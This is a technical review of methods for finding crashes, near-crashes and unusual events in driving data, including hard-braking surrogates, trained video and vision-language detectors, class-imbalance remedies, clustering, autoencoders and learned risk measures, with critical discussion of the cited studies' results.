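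### Hard braking and crash risk on road segments

A single hard-braking event is ambiguous, but many together may still show where driving is dangerous. Li, Shahane and colleagues (2026), in *From Lagging to Leading*, tested this on about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. The hard-braking events came from cars using navigation through Google's Android Auto in September 2025, and the crashes from ten years of police reports. They modelled each segment's expected number of crashes as the distance driven there multiplied by a crash rate, which depended on hard braking per mile, road type, number of lanes, ramps and curves. The model was a negative binomial regression for counts, which allows for large differences between segments.

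Segments with more hard braking had more crashes in both states, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The relation was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient for hard braking was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the model uses the natural logarithm of the hard-braking rate, as the results table suggests, a segment with ten times as much hard braking has about 70% more crashes per mile in Virginia but only about 5% more in California. Li and colleagues suggest that differences in traffic, roads and driving habits explain the gap. The braking data cover a single recent month, so the relation can reflect only conditions that stay the same for years, such as the layout of a road. Li and colleagues also do not state how hard a driver has to brake for an event to count.

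The ratio of hard braking to crashes also depends on the type of road, so no single factor converts one count into the other. In California, the average rates correspond to about 4,000 hard-braking events per police-reported crash on local roads and about 600 on controlled-access highways. Many of the events are probably reactions to slow traffic. *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* lists congestion, lane merges and toll facilities as frequent causes.

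Hard braking is much more common than crashes, though. Li and colleagues found hard braking on 18 times as many road segments as had reported crashes, so engineers can use it to find dangerous places where few crashes have happened yet. On one short stretch between two busy freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, vehicles joining from one ramp cross the path of vehicles leaving by the next, about 100 metres on. The stretch had more than 80 crashes in ten years, and drivers braked hard there more than 70 times as often as on the average Californian freeway. The braking data don't include the positions of other cars, so engineers could not build a scenario from them, but they could use the data to decide where to put a camera.

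## Neural networks trained on labelled driving events

A rule can detect only events that an engineer has defined in numbers. Supervised learning uses labelled examples instead. People or programs label stretches of driving as "crash", "near-crash" or "normal", and a neural network learns to assign these labels. The network is a formula that turns a recording into one score per label, using thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights so that the correct label scores higher. A trained network can combine many weak signs of danger that nobody would think to write down as thresholds, but how well it works depends on the examples it was trained on.

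### Grids, time series and video

Beglerovic, Ruebsam and colleagues (2019) point out in *Polar Occupancy Map* that neural networks need inputs of a fixed size. The number of vehicles around a car, however, can change from moment to moment. A bird's-eye grid solves this problem by dividing the road around the ego vehicle into square cells and recording whether each cell is occupied and how fast the occupant is moving. An area 100 metres long and 20 metres wide with half-metre cells always gives 8,000 cells, however many vehicles are in it. The grid has the same form as a digital image, with occupancy and speed in place of colours, so engineers can use networks developed for photographs.

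Each grid shows one moment, so the software represents movement by adding layers for earlier moments or by drawing past positions into the same layer in a fading shade. In a cut-in, the other car then has a trail that slants from its old lane into the ego vehicle's lane. *Spatiotemporal representation of driving scenarios and classification using neural networks* (Gruner, Henzler and colleagues, 2017) is an early comparison of such representations. Each was built from the same kind of object list, which combined data from several sensors, and was used to train networks to classify scenarios. The networks classified scenarios best with a representation called a Stacked Velocity Grid, which includes information over time.

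A grid can also show which areas the sensors could not observe. In *Long-Term Occupancy Grid Prediction Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), each cell stores the evidence that it is occupied, *M*_O, and the evidence that it is free, *M*_F. The probability that the cell is occupied is *M*_O + 0.5 × (1 − *M*_O − *M*_F). A cell hidden behind a parked van has no evidence either way, so this probability is 0.5. A list of detected vehicles does not distinguish that cell from an empty one.

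The second type of input is a time series of the car's own motion. The *Data Dictionary for SynSHRP 2 Dataset* describes a version of the SHRP 2 events in which synthetic still images replace the video. Each event has eight signals, recorded about ten times a second: acceleration along three axes, speed, brake pedal, lane width and the distances to the two lane boundaries. Other recordings add the yaw rate. Five seconds of the eight signals are only 400 numbers, which suits a small network, but they contain almost nothing about other road users. Different events can also produce similar signals. *DuST* (2024), which combines SHRP 2 video with acceleration data, notes that the signals of near-crashes and tyre strikes closely resemble those of crashes.

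Video shows the other road users, but it is a far larger input. *ScVLM* (Shi, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) used five-second clips of SHRP 2 front-camera video at 15 frames per second. At 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, such a clip contains about 11 million numbers. The network has to learn from the pixels alone what a vehicle is and how fast it is approaching, so developers usually start with one already trained on other images or videos.

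### One event from recording to reviewer

Suppose a car pulls in 25 metres ahead of a SHRP 2 participant, who brakes hard. The software cuts the trip video into five-second clips that start one second apart, and the network scores each clip. In this example, with invented scores, a clip from ten seconds before the cut-in gets 0.97 for "normal". The clip centred on the braking gets 0.81 for "near-crash", 0.09 for "crash", 0.08 for "normal" and 0.02 for "tyre strike". The clips just before and after it contain most of the same braking and also score high for "near-crash", so the software merges them all into one candidate event.

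A reviewer then watches the candidate event with a few seconds on either side, applies the written definition of a near-crash, and marks where the event begins and ends. If the developer had set the threshold at 0.9, the reviewer would not have seen this event. The network flags candidates, as the triggers first did in SHRP 2, and people still make the final decision.

Miao, Zhang and Flannagan (2020), in *Driver Behavior Extraction from Videos in Naturalistic Driving Datasets with 3D ConvNets*, built this kind of pipeline to find drivers using phones. They scored eight-second clips that started every two seconds, then labelled each two-second piece by a vote among the clips covering it. They merged pieces with the same label if they were no more than four seconds apart. About 79% of the extracted stretches contained the behaviour the network had assigned to them. The network was only somewhat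 better than chance at finding the exact start and end of the behaviour, which a scenario also needs.

### Learning from rule-made labels

Early networks for driving scenarios mostly classified ordinary manoeuvres, and labels were scarce. *Time Series Segmentation for Driving Scenario Detection with Fully Convolutional Networks* (Elspas, Klose and colleagues, 2021) used a rule to generate the labels. The team, most of them at Porsche, had 105 hours of signals from nine cars. Their rule labelled a cut-in when the sideways distance between another car and the path that the ego vehicle was about to take shrank from above 1.5 metres to below 1 metre, unless the ego vehicle was itself crossing a lane marking. It found 472 cut-ins, which took up 0.7% of the recorded time.

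The team then trained a convolutional network on these labels. Such a network slides small filters along the data and learns which patterns the filters should respond to. It estimated the probability that each moment belonged to a cut-in, and the software joined consecutive moments above 0.5 into events. The network found 463 of the rule's 472 cut-ins and flagged 86 stretches that the rule had not. To check both methods, the team labelled part of the data by hand. Against the hand labels, the rule had 95% precision and 74% recall, and the network had 91% precision and 80% recall. When the team stopped training earlier, the network's recall rose to 82% and its precision fell to 87%.

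The network found cut-ins that the rule had missed, although its only examples came from the rule. It could do this because a rule misses many events by accident, for instance when the camera briefly loses a lane marking. These events look almost like the labelled ones, so the network scores them high despite the missing label. In a parallel experiment on lane changes, reviewers checked 413 detections that the network made and the rule did not, and found 86 real lane changes and 46 cases in which the car had briefly crossed the marking. These short clips took far less time to check than 105 hours of driving. The team suggests using these mismatches to improve the rules.

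Hoek, Caesar and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Convolutional Networks for Complex Traffic Scenario Classification*, point out that large grid cells distort the shapes of vehicles, while small cells make a huge grid that is mostly empty. The grids of Gruner and Beglerovic also left out the lane markings. Hoek and colleagues instead represented each moment as a graph, a set of connected points. Each vehicle is a point with a position, heading and speed. Points with zero speed, placed every three metres along the lane centrelines, represent the road. The network repeatedly updates each point with a weighted average of the points connected to it, then combines the moments with a convolution over time.

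The team labelled 652 sequences by hand from nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of test-fleet logs, using seven scenario classes and "no scenario". They scored the network by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall, averaged across the classes. The network reached 58.4%, against 12.5% for random guessing. Without the map, the score fell to 29.8%. The network labelled only 48% of cut-in moments correctly, compared with 59% for an older graph network that the team adapted for comparison. The dataset has only 77 cut-ins.

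Hoek and colleagues started from the scenarios in the EU's approval rules and removed those they could not find in public datasets, including collision avoidance and emergency braking. None of the seven classes is an emergency, so the detector helps collect cut-ins for a scenario database but does not identify which ones are dangerous.

### Video networks and vision-language models

Shi and colleagues compared five video networks on real driving data from SHRP 2, consisting of 1,063 crashes, 774 tyre strikes, 6,782 near-crashes and 8,497 segments of normal driving. They used 70% of the clips for training, 10% for tuning and 20% for testing. The best network was SlowFast, a convolutional network that processes video at two frame rates at once. It labelled 91.7% of the test clips correctly, compared with about 50% for always answering "normal". Its balanced accuracy, the average of the recall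 for each of the four classes, was only 78.7%. Given the class sizes, recall on crashes and tyre strikes must have averaged about 60%.

Contrastive learning was better at identifying the type of conflict, such as a conflict with a vehicle ahead or a pedestrian. It trains one network on the video and another on the words of the label, so that matching pairs get similar outputs. The best such network, X-CLIP, chose the right type out of 16 in 76.6% of cases, against 72.1% for SlowFast. Always answering "conflict with a lead vehicle" would have been right about 37% of the time. X-CLIP's balanced accuracy was only 49.3%, probably because some types have few examples. The whole set had only 64 conflicts with cyclists, of which about 45 would have been in the training data.

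*ScVLM* also produces a written description of each event. A vision-language model, which takes in images or video and answers in text, describes the weather and surroundings. A language model then combines this description with the labels from the two trained networks. Shi and colleagues used both language models without further training, so only the video networks learned from driving events. For safety-critical events, *ScVLM*'s descriptions overlapped more with human-written ones than the descriptions from ten other models did.

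Bhat, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the vision-language model itself in *VLM-AutoDrive*. They started with about 10,000 dashcam videos from the company Nexar, each 40 seconds long. Of these, 1,000 showed a collision and 9,000 a near-collision. They cut the videos into clips of four to six seconds, which gave 43,000 clips of normal driving, 9,000 near-collisions and 1,000 collisions. They also had other AI models write captions, questions and explanations for the clips, which brought the training material to about 349,000 items.

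The test set had 198 clips, 66 of each class. Before this training, NVIDIA's Cosmos-Reason1 labelled almost every clip as normal driving. It found none of the collisions and got 35% of the clips right, about the same as guessing. After training, it got 77% right. It labelled 38 clips as collisions, 36 of them correctly, but missed the other 30 collisions. Its F1 score for collisions, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rose from 0 to 0.69. A second model, NVILA, got 86% of the clips right and had an F1 score of 0.79 for collisions.

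The reported precision and recall also imply that, of the 30 collisions the trained Cosmos-Reason1 missed, it labelled at least 20 as near-collisions and at most 10 as normal driving. Labelling a collision as a near-collision is a minor error in scenario mining, because a reviewer will still watch the clip. Video alone may not be enough to tell whether a collision occurred. *iFinder* (2025) describes a Nexar video in which the car brakes sharply and stops very close to the vehicle ahead, with no visible damage, so the footage does not show whether they touched. It recommends adding sound or motion data.

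In further tests by Bhat and colleagues, accuracy rose from 41% at one frame per second to 76% at 30, because a collision may be visible for less than half a second. A version of NVILA about four times as large did slightly worse than the smaller one, which they take as a sign that the amount of data was limiting performance. A reviewer might value an explanation of the model's reasoning, but when they asked Cosmos-Reason1 to give one before answering, accuracy fell from 77% to 63%.

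*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) uses less computation for training. Its detector, VLAAD, keeps a pretrained video model unchanged and trains only small added layers, one of which gives the probability of a collision. Other developers use the same kind of dashcam data to predict collisions. *BADAS* (2025), for example, fine-tuned a video model on Nexar's public set of 1,500 videos to warn drivers before a collision. A mining tool has an easier task because it can also use the video recorded after the event.

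### Training when events are rare

A network that labels every clip "normal" is right on 81% of the 53,000 Nexar clips. Training pushes a network toward this because the few collisions add little to the total error. When Bhat and colleagues trained on the clips in their original proportions, the F1 score for collisions stayed at zero.

The simplest way to handle class imbalance is to change how often the network sees each class. Bhat and colleagues repeated the collision clips 15 times and the near-collisions twice, which raised the collision F1 to 0.64. Elspas and colleagues instead discarded 80% of the sequences without a cut-in. Repetition adds no new collisions, though, and a network may memorise the few it has. SMOTE creates synthetic examples by interpolating between two similar examples of the rare class. With time series, the result may no longer belong to that class. If one driver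 brakes at 0.4 g in the first second of a clip and another at 0.4 g in the third, the example halfway between them brakes twice at 0.2 g, which is ordinary driving.

Class weights make errors on rare classes count for more without changing the data. Hoek and colleagues gave each class the weight *N* / (*k* × *n*), where *N* is the number of all examples, *k* the number of classes and *n* the number of examples in the class, so that every class has the same total weight. For the Nexar clips, the weights would be about 0.4 for normal driving, 2 for near-collisions and 18 for collisions. Guo (2021), in *Driving Risk Evaluation Web Application*, used class weights in a network that detects crashes and near-crashes from motion data.

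Focal loss gives more weight to individual examples that the network classifies poorly. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is −α(1 − *p*)^γ log *p* for one example, where *p* is the score of the correct label, α the class weight and γ a number the developer chooses. With γ = 0, this is the ordinary weighted loss, and a misclassified clip with *p* = 0.1 counts about 22 times as much as an easy one of the same class with *p* = 0.9. With γ = 2, it counts about 1,800 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on difficult clips, including any that are mislabelled.

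Alhamdan, Alosaimi and colleagues (2026), in *CBANet*, tested SMOTE, class weights and focal loss together. Twenty people drove the same car on a 17-kilometre city route, for about 53 hours in total, and the network sorted four-second windows into normal driving, harsh braking, harsh acceleration and harsh turning. With SMOTE and class weights, the average F1 over the four classes was 0.91. Adding focal loss lowered it to 0.85 with γ at 1 or 2, and to between 0.79 and 0.81 with γ from 3 to 5. Alhamdan and colleagues explain that SMOTE and class weights had already evened out the classes, so focal loss put too much emphasis on difficult examples. They did not test focal loss without the other two, so the result is not evidence against using it alone.

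All three remedies train the network as if crashes were common, so its crash scores come out too high. Of the clips from ordinary driving that it scores 0.8 for "crash", usually far fewer than 80% contain one.

### From test scores to false alarms

The SHRP 2 project searched 5,512,900 trip files and lists about 8,800 crashes and near-crashes. If no trip contains more than one of these events, about one trip in 626 has one. A hypothetical detector with 95% recall would flag 8,360 of the 8,800 trips with an event. Its precision, the share of flagged trips that contain an event, would then depend on how often it also flags the 5,504,100 trips without one.

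| | 1% false alarms per trip | 0.1% false alarms per trip |
|---|---|---|
| Trips with an event, flagged | 8,360 | 8,360 |
| Trips without an event, flagged | 55,041 | 5,504 |
| Precision on all SHRP 2 trips | 13% | 60% |
| Precision on a test set with half events, half normal | 99.0% | 99.9% |

The last row shows why balanced test sets hide the problem. The two detectors look almost the same on such a set, but in the full data about one in eight of one detector's flags is correct, compared with about three in five of the other's. If π is the share of trips with an event, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, precision is *r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π)). Balancing the test set raises π from 0.16% to 50% and leaves *r* and *f* unchanged.

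Most of the tests described so far are closer to the last row. Half of the clips in *ScVLM* and two thirds of the test clips in *VLM-AutoDrive* contain an event. *Investigating Spatiotemporal Redundancy in Video Transformer for Collision Anticipation* (2026) describes the public Nexar benchmark as 750 videos with a collision or near-collision and 750 without. Hoek and colleagues chose a score that suits rare classes, but their data consist of sequences selected for containing a scenario. From the counts and durations they give, scenarios take up roughly 70% of the time and cut-ins about 7%, which is ten times the share of cut-ins in the recordings of Elspas and colleagues.

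Detectors score short clips, so their false-alarm rate must be much lower per clip than per trip. SHRP 2 contains over a million hours of driving, or about 720 million five-second clips, with about 130 clips per trip. To raise a false alarm in only 1% of trips, a detector can wrongly flag only about one normal clip in 13,000. In the test by Bhat and colleagues, the trained Cosmos-Reason1 wrongly flagged 4 of 66 normal clips and NVILA flagged 2. At NVILA's rate, one hour of driving would produce about 20 false alarms. The true rate on ordinary roads may be lower, because the normal clips came from videos that also contained an event. But 66 clips are far too few to measure it. Even if a detector made no errors on them, its true rate could be as high as 4%.

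A detector with low precision can still be useful for mining. If a reviewer needs one minute per flagged trip, the detector with 1% false alarms creates about 1,060 hours of work, and the one with 0.1% creates about 230. Both are small compared with a million hours of video. The hard-braking trigger was no more precise than the weaker detector, with crashes and near-crashes making up about 11% of its hits. But the number of flagged clips is not a reliable measure of exposure unless the clips have been reviewed.

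### What the labels leave out

A network with four labels divides its scores among those four, so a clip of something unlike any training example, such as a mattress sliding off a roof rack, still gets one of them, often "normal". A developer who wants to find near-crashes involving cyclists needs examples of them, and SHRP 2 has only a few dozen. More training on common types of event does not help much in finding these rarer ones.

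Gaps in the labelling rules also carry over to the network. SHRP 2's triggers were likely to miss near-crashes in which only the other road user reacted, so most of these probably have no label and could even end up among the normal examples, in which case the network learns that they are normal. The network of Elspas and colleagues did recover cut-ins that the rule had missed, but the rule had missed those by accident. When a rule always misses one kind of event, the network has no similar labelled examples to learn from.

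The labels can also make a network's score misleadingly high. In *CBANet*, a program wrote the labels by applying fixed limits to acceleration and speed, for example 0.35 g for harsh braking. The network received the same signals as input, so its accuracy of 96% mostly shows that it learned to reproduce the program's labels. The team checked these labels against manoeuvres that drivers had performed on request, and they matched, which confirms that the program recognises harsh braking but not that the braking was dangerous. *How Much Is Too Much?* (2025) proposes replacing fixed limits with labels that adapt to each driver and over time.

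The same gap affects recall, which researchers usually compute from the events on the list, so an event that neither the triggers nor the reviewers found does not count as missed. If the network finds such an event, the event counts as a false alarm until someone watches the clip. Reviewing apparent false alarms is therefore one of the few ways to extend the list, but it only finds events that resemble the known ones. To find the others, researchers use methods that need no event labels, such as autoencoders, which learn to reproduce ordinary driving and reproduce unusual driving poorly.

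## Finding unusual events without labels

Methods that need no event labels assume that most recorded driving is ordinary and that hazards look different from it. The software learns what ordinary driving looks like and scores each stretch of a recording by how far it departs from the ordinary. People then review the highest-scoring stretches. Nobody has to define a near-crash or collect examples beforehand, so the search could in principle find events that no rule or training label covers. It also finds other rare events, including harmless ones, and tracking errors.

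### Clustering similar scenarios

Clustering software groups similar scenarios, and an engineer then examines and names each group. In *Toward Unsupervised Test Scenario Extraction for Automated Driving Systems*, Weber, Thiem and Konigorski (2022) applied clustering to the inD drone recordings from Aachen and examined one intersection, Bendplatz, in detail.

The software first treats each car in turn as the ego vehicle and keeps only encounters in which another road user's path comes within one metre of the car's path and the post-encroachment time (PET) is at most three seconds. About 14% of the vehicles, 15% of the cyclists and 4% of the pedestrians at Bendplatz remain. This filter is itself a rule, and it removes emergencies that PET misses, such as a cyclist's hard stop at the kerb, before the clustering begins.

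The next step is feature selection. inD gives eleven quantities for each road user at each moment, and several repeat each other, such as speed in two coordinate systems. Principal feature analysis groups the quantities that vary together and keeps one from each group. Seven were enough to retain 95% of the variation: two position coordinates, the heading, and velocity and acceleration in two directions.

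The software then draws each scenario on a bird's-eye grid of 32 by 32 one-metre cells, centred on the ego vehicle's position at one key moment. One layer shows the paths of the ego vehicle and the nearest challenger, along with the cells that other road users occupy. Four more layers hold the velocities and accelerations. Every scenario becomes 5,120 numbers, regardless of its duration or the number of road users, and a further compression step shortens this list. The key moment is when either the ego vehicle or the challenger turns fastest. This suits turning manoeuvres, but when both drive straight, small steering corrections probably determine the chosen moment.

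Hierarchical clustering starts with every scenario as its own cluster and keeps merging the two most similar clusters until only one is left. The version that worked best uses Ward's rule, in which merging clusters A and B costs

*n*_A *n*_B / (*n*_A + *n*_B) × *d*²,

where *n*_A and *n*_B are the numbers of scenarios in the clusters and *d* is the distance between their centres. The cost can serve as a score for unusualness, since a scenario that joins the others only at a high cost is unlike them. Engineers set the number of clusters by choosing where to stop merging.

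Weber and colleagues labelled the 369 encounters between two vehicles at Bendplatz using a rule set written for that intersection. It assigns each encounter one of ten labels, such as one vehicle following another. Each cluster takes its most common label, and the accuracy is the share of scenarios whose own label matches their cluster's. With one cluster, the accuracy is 35%, because 130 of the 369 are following scenarios. It jumps by around 20% between four and five clusters, reaches 76% with 20, and levels off at 84% with 41.

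The 84% therefore measures agreement with a rule set, which Weber and colleagues say is not ground truth either. It does not rise when the clustering finds a distinction that the rules lack. For example, if the clustering separated eight following scenarios in which the car ahead suddenly reverses, the rules would still label all eight "follow", and the accuracy would be the same as if they had been grouped with ordinary following. The accuracy also depends on the number of clusters, because splitting a cluster can never lower it, and with 369 clusters, one per scenario, it would be 100%. At 41 clusters, the average cluster holds nine scenarios, and there are four times as many clusters as labels.

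With 20 clusters, one contained 48 scenarios in which one vehicle turned off and the other stayed in its lane, plus a single following scenario. Another mixed following and turning scenarios, and only 35% of its scenarios matched its main label. Raising the number of clusters to 32 separated the two types. The clusters reflect the geometry of an encounter much more than its danger, which suits building a catalogue of functional scenarios. Engineers can also use the clusters as labels to train a network.

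The hand-written rules assign the illegal U-turns in the data to a category called "Special", which holds anything that fits no other category. A rule set with such a category is already a simple way to find unusual events.

### Autoencoders and distance in the learned space

An autoencoder is a neural network with an encoder, which compresses a recording into a short list of numbers called an embedding, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild the recording from the embedding. The simplest anomaly score is the reconstruction error, ‖*x* − *x̂*‖², the squared difference between the recording *x* and the rebuilt version *x̂*. If the embedding has only eight numbers, the network learns to use them for what varies in ordinary driving, such as when a lane change starts and how long it takes. Those numbers don't capture a swerve out and back, so the rebuilt path is too smooth and the error is large.

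The reconstruction error also depends on how much there is to reconstruct, so a dense but orderly queue can have a larger error than a single car driving the wrong way on an empty road. An alternative is to measure instead how isolated a scenario's embedding is from all the others.

In *Detecting Edge Cases from Trajectory Datasets Using Deep Learning Based Outlier Detection* (2024), Sonntag, Vater and colleagues applied this distance to exiD, a set of drone recordings of German motorway entrances and exits. They treated each of 50,000 vehicles as the ego vehicle once and cut the resulting 210 hours of driving into about 100,000 scenarios of up to ten seconds. One autoencoder compresses each moment into 64 numbers that describe the lane markings, the ego vehicle's speed and the vehicles within 50 metres. A second autoencoder compresses every other moment of a scenario into a single embedding,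 from which it has to rebuild those moments and predict the ones it skipped.

Each scenario's score is the distance from its embedding to its tenth-nearest neighbour. The team also used manoeuvre classes, such as lane change and cut-in, to pull similar scenarios together during training, so the method needs rules for classifying manoeuvres but no danger labels.

About 15 of the 100,000 scenarios had a distance above 0.35, far from the rest. Two of the highest-scoring scenarios were data errors. In one, a vehicle appeared to drive backwards at high speed, and in the other, the tracking software had recorded one vehicle as two overlapping ones. In one real event, a truck abandoned its exit and drove slowly from the exit lane back onto the motorway. In another, a car crossed several lanes and a solid line and stopped in the emergency lane.

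Sonntag and colleagues showed 21 developers of automated driving short overhead videos of the 15 highest-scoring scenarios, excluding data errors, and of ten random scenarios. The developers rated the random ones as mostly normal, while their ratings of the high-scoring ones were spread about evenly from "normal" to "very unusual". The score was therefore better than random selection at finding unusual scenarios, but it also picked out many that looked unremarkable to experts. About 80% of the developers said that at least one of the 25 videos showed an edge case, a rare or novel situation that needs special attention in design. A single video was enough for a developer to say this, and about half of them named the one of a car that stopped on the emergency lane.

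The score is also higher for events that are nearly unique. If a manoeuvre occurs once in the data, its tenth-nearest neighbour is something quite different, so the distance is large. If it occurs twenty times, the tenth-nearest neighbour is probably another example of the same manoeuvre, so the distance is small. A type of hazard can therefore lose its high score as a dataset grows, even if it is no more common per kilometre.

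### Road users who depart from the forecast

A forecasting model receives the first part of a scene and predicts how everyone will move next. The anomaly score is the difference between this forecast and what happened. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, computed it for each vehicle at each moment as

*e* = position error in metres + 0.5 × speed error in metres per second.

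A car that is 1.5 metres from its forecast position and 2 m/s off its forecast speed has a score of 2.5. Taking the largest score in a scene matched measures of danger best among several ways of combining the scores.

Lyu and colleagues cut NGSIM recordings of a 640-metre stretch of the US 101 freeway into 28,982 five-second scenes, each with an ego vehicle and up to six neighbours. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, uses the first 2.5 seconds of each scene to forecast the next 2.5. Its forecast positions were off by 1.28 metres on average. An isolation forest then repeatedly splits the data at random and flags a scene as anomalous if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest.

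The user of an isolation forest sets the share of anomalies in advance, and Lyu and colleagues chose 15%. The number of flagged scenes therefore does not measure how dangerous the road is, because the same setting would flag about 15% of the scenes on a very safe road. Lyu and colleagues also tried 10% and 20% and found almost the same ranking each time, as expected, because the setting only moves the cut-off.

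For comparison, they flagged every scene with a time to collision (TTC) below 1.5 seconds. They also ran a second isolation forest on four physical quantities: the smallest TTC, the smallest distance, the largest speed difference and the largest acceleration.

| Scenes flagged by the forecasting method | Number |
|---|---|
| Also flagged by both comparison methods | 1,713 |
| Also flagged by the TTC rule only | 219 |
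| Also flagged by the second isolation forest only | 512 |
| Flagged by neither | 388 |
| Total | 2,832 |

The 388 scenes are the reason to use the method. In the one Lyu and colleagues show, the car ahead drifts sideways and the driver behind brakes abruptly, although the TTC never falls below the limit. But the forecasting method did not flag 1,575 (45%) of the 3,507 scenes that the TTC rule flagged. In these scenes, vehicles approached each other fast, but in a way the model could predict.

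It is hard to tell which method was right about these scenes. If these 2,832 are 15% of the scenes compared, there were about 18,900 in all, and the TTC rule flagged nearly one in five. It is very unlikely that all of those were dangerous. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) argues that countless events with a TTC below 1.5 seconds end safely, so such measures can rank events by severity but cannot give the absolute risk. Lyu and colleagues had no crash records to check against. Their score's rank correlation with the smallest TTC was only −0.24, and its strongest correlation with any of their five measures of danger was 0.31. They attribute this to the limits of the measures, which mostly compare two vehicles at a time. It may also be that much of what the model scores as surprising is not dangerous.

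Some of the surprises may come from faulty position data rather than unusual driving. Lyu and colleagues discarded scenes in which a vehicle jumped more than ten metres between two frames. The frames are a tenth of a second apart, so this filter removes only jumps that imply speeds above 100 m/s. A false jump of three metres stays in the data, and one such jump can be enough to flag a scene because the scene's score is its largest error.

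The SHRP 2 triggers miss emergencies in which only the other driver reacted. Forecasting can detect these because the software computes an error for every vehicle in the scene.

### Risk measures learned from ordinary driving

The same idea can produce a criticality measure that adapts to the situation. *A Unified Probabilistic Approach to Traffic Conflict Detection* (Jiao, Calvert and colleagues, 2024) treats a conflict as an extreme case of ordinary spacing. Its model learns how much distance drivers usually keep in a given context, including the speeds and the other vehicle's direction and length. It assumes that the logarithm of the distance follows a bell curve whose centre and width depend on the context. *F*(*s*) is the share of drivers in that context who keep a distance smaller than *s*.

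From this share they compute the conflict intensity

*n* = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − *F*(*s*)).

*n* is the number of similar encounters needed for a 50% chance that at least one is closer than the present one. It is about 69 if 1% of drivers come closer, and about 2 if 28% do.

Jiao and colleagues trained the model on lane changes in highD and tested it on near-crashes from the 100-Car study, recorded in the United States more than 15 years earlier. They could reconstruct the movements of both vehicles in 180 of the 828 crashes and near-crashes in that study's database. They used 66 near-crashes that began with at least three calm seconds. They counted a warning in the first three seconds as a false alarm and one in the three seconds before the vehicles were closest as a success.

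The learned measure worked best with a threshold of *n* = 17, which corresponds to the closest 4% of encounters. It warned in 63 of the 66 near-crashes, with three false alarms. Plain TTC, with a threshold of 4.2 seconds, warned in 62, with no false alarms. The transfer from German lane changes to American near-crashes is remarkable, but the test shows no advantage over TTC, a formula from the 1970s. Most of the 66 events were conflicts with a vehicle ahead or behind, which TTC was designed for. Jiao and colleagues also chose each threshold on the same 66 events, which inflates the results for all the measures.

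With the same thresholds, the two measures flagged 750 conflicts among highD's own 13,364 lane changes. The learned measure alone flagged 665, TTC alone flagged 18, and both flagged 67. TTC misses a car that moves in close alongside another without being on a collision course, while the learned measure covers all directions. But nobody checked how many of the 665 were dangerous, and a threshold at the closest 4% will flag some encounters in any set of lane changes.

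Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026) developed this into the Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*. GSSM uses a neural network to estimate the usual spacing and can include further context, such as road surface condition. It still learns only from ordinary driving, without crash labels.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, object that this type of score measures rarity, which is not the same as danger. Their alternative uses recorded crashes and near-crashes, but only to say which of two moments is riskier. A moment shortly before impact is riskier than an earlier one in the same event, and a moment from a conflict is riskier than one from normal driving. A copy of any moment with a smaller gap or a higher closing speed is riskier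 than the original. The network gives each moment *o* a score *R*(*o*), and training fits the probability that moment *a* is riskier than moment *b* to

1 / (1 + e^(−(*R*(*a*) − *R*(*b*)))).

Learning from such an order is called ordinal learning. A few events yield many pairs, so 180 conflicts and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study were enough for training. Li and colleagues tested the network on held-out 100-Car events and on crashes from SHRP 2, a dataset they had not used in training. The table gives each measure's precision when it detects at least 90% of the dangerous events. It also gives the average warning time before impact, or before the most critical moment of a near-crash, at a threshold with at least 90% precision.

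| Measure | 100-Car precision | 100-Car warning time | SHRP 2 precision | SHRP 2 warning time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC in two dimensions | 65% | 3.3 s | 90% detection not reached | 1.8 s |
| Time advantage (a predicted PET) | 98% | 2.9 s | 76% | 0.8 s |
| Emergency Index (evasive effort needed) | 97% | 3.5 s | 70% | 2.1 s |
| GSSM | 97% | 3.5 s | 94% | 2.6 s |
| Ordinal learning | 99% | 4.3 s | 94% | 6.0 s |

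On the 100-Car events, GSSM is about as good as the better formulas. On the SHRP 2 crashes, GSSM keeps most of its precision while the formulas do much worse, which is the best evidence here that ordinary driving contains information about real crashes. The network that also learned from crashes matches GSSM's precision and warns much earlier, though some of this advantage may come from recognising the type of recording. The 100-Car conflict sequences begin 4.5 seconds before impact, or somewhat earlier, so an average warning time of 4.3 seconds suggests that the score is often high almost from the start.

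As with the networks trained on labels, precision on these test sets does not predict precision on whole trips. On the 100-Car data, a detector that always warned would have had 58% precision. On SHRP 2, averaged over detection rates from 90% to 100%, the ordinal network wrongly flagged 14% of the safe sequences and GSSM 24%, far too many for searching ordinary driving.

Physics can also provide a measure of risk in all directions without training. In *Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration*, Cheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) define evasive acceleration as the smallest constant relative acceleration between two road users, in any direction, that would prevent their collision. They tested how well it distinguishes 658 reconstructed crashes from the most dangerous moment of each of 44,180 ordinary conflicts from five datasets. In the last 1.5 seconds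 before impact, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.90, compared with 0.20 to 0.81 for the other formulas. The crashes and conflicts came from different sources, which may have made them easier to tell apart, and Cheng and colleagues did not compare their measure with a learned one such as GSSM.

### Unusual and dangerous are different things

All the label-free methods assume that dangerous driving is unusual, but unusual driving can be harmless and dangerous driving can be common. An illegal U-turn on an empty road is far from every cluster and departs completely from the forecast, but endangers nobody. A truck that returns slowly from an exit lane with no one behind it is also harmless. These false alarms only take time to review, and a test engineer may still want to test the scenario, since the same U-turn in front of an automated vehicle could be dangerous.

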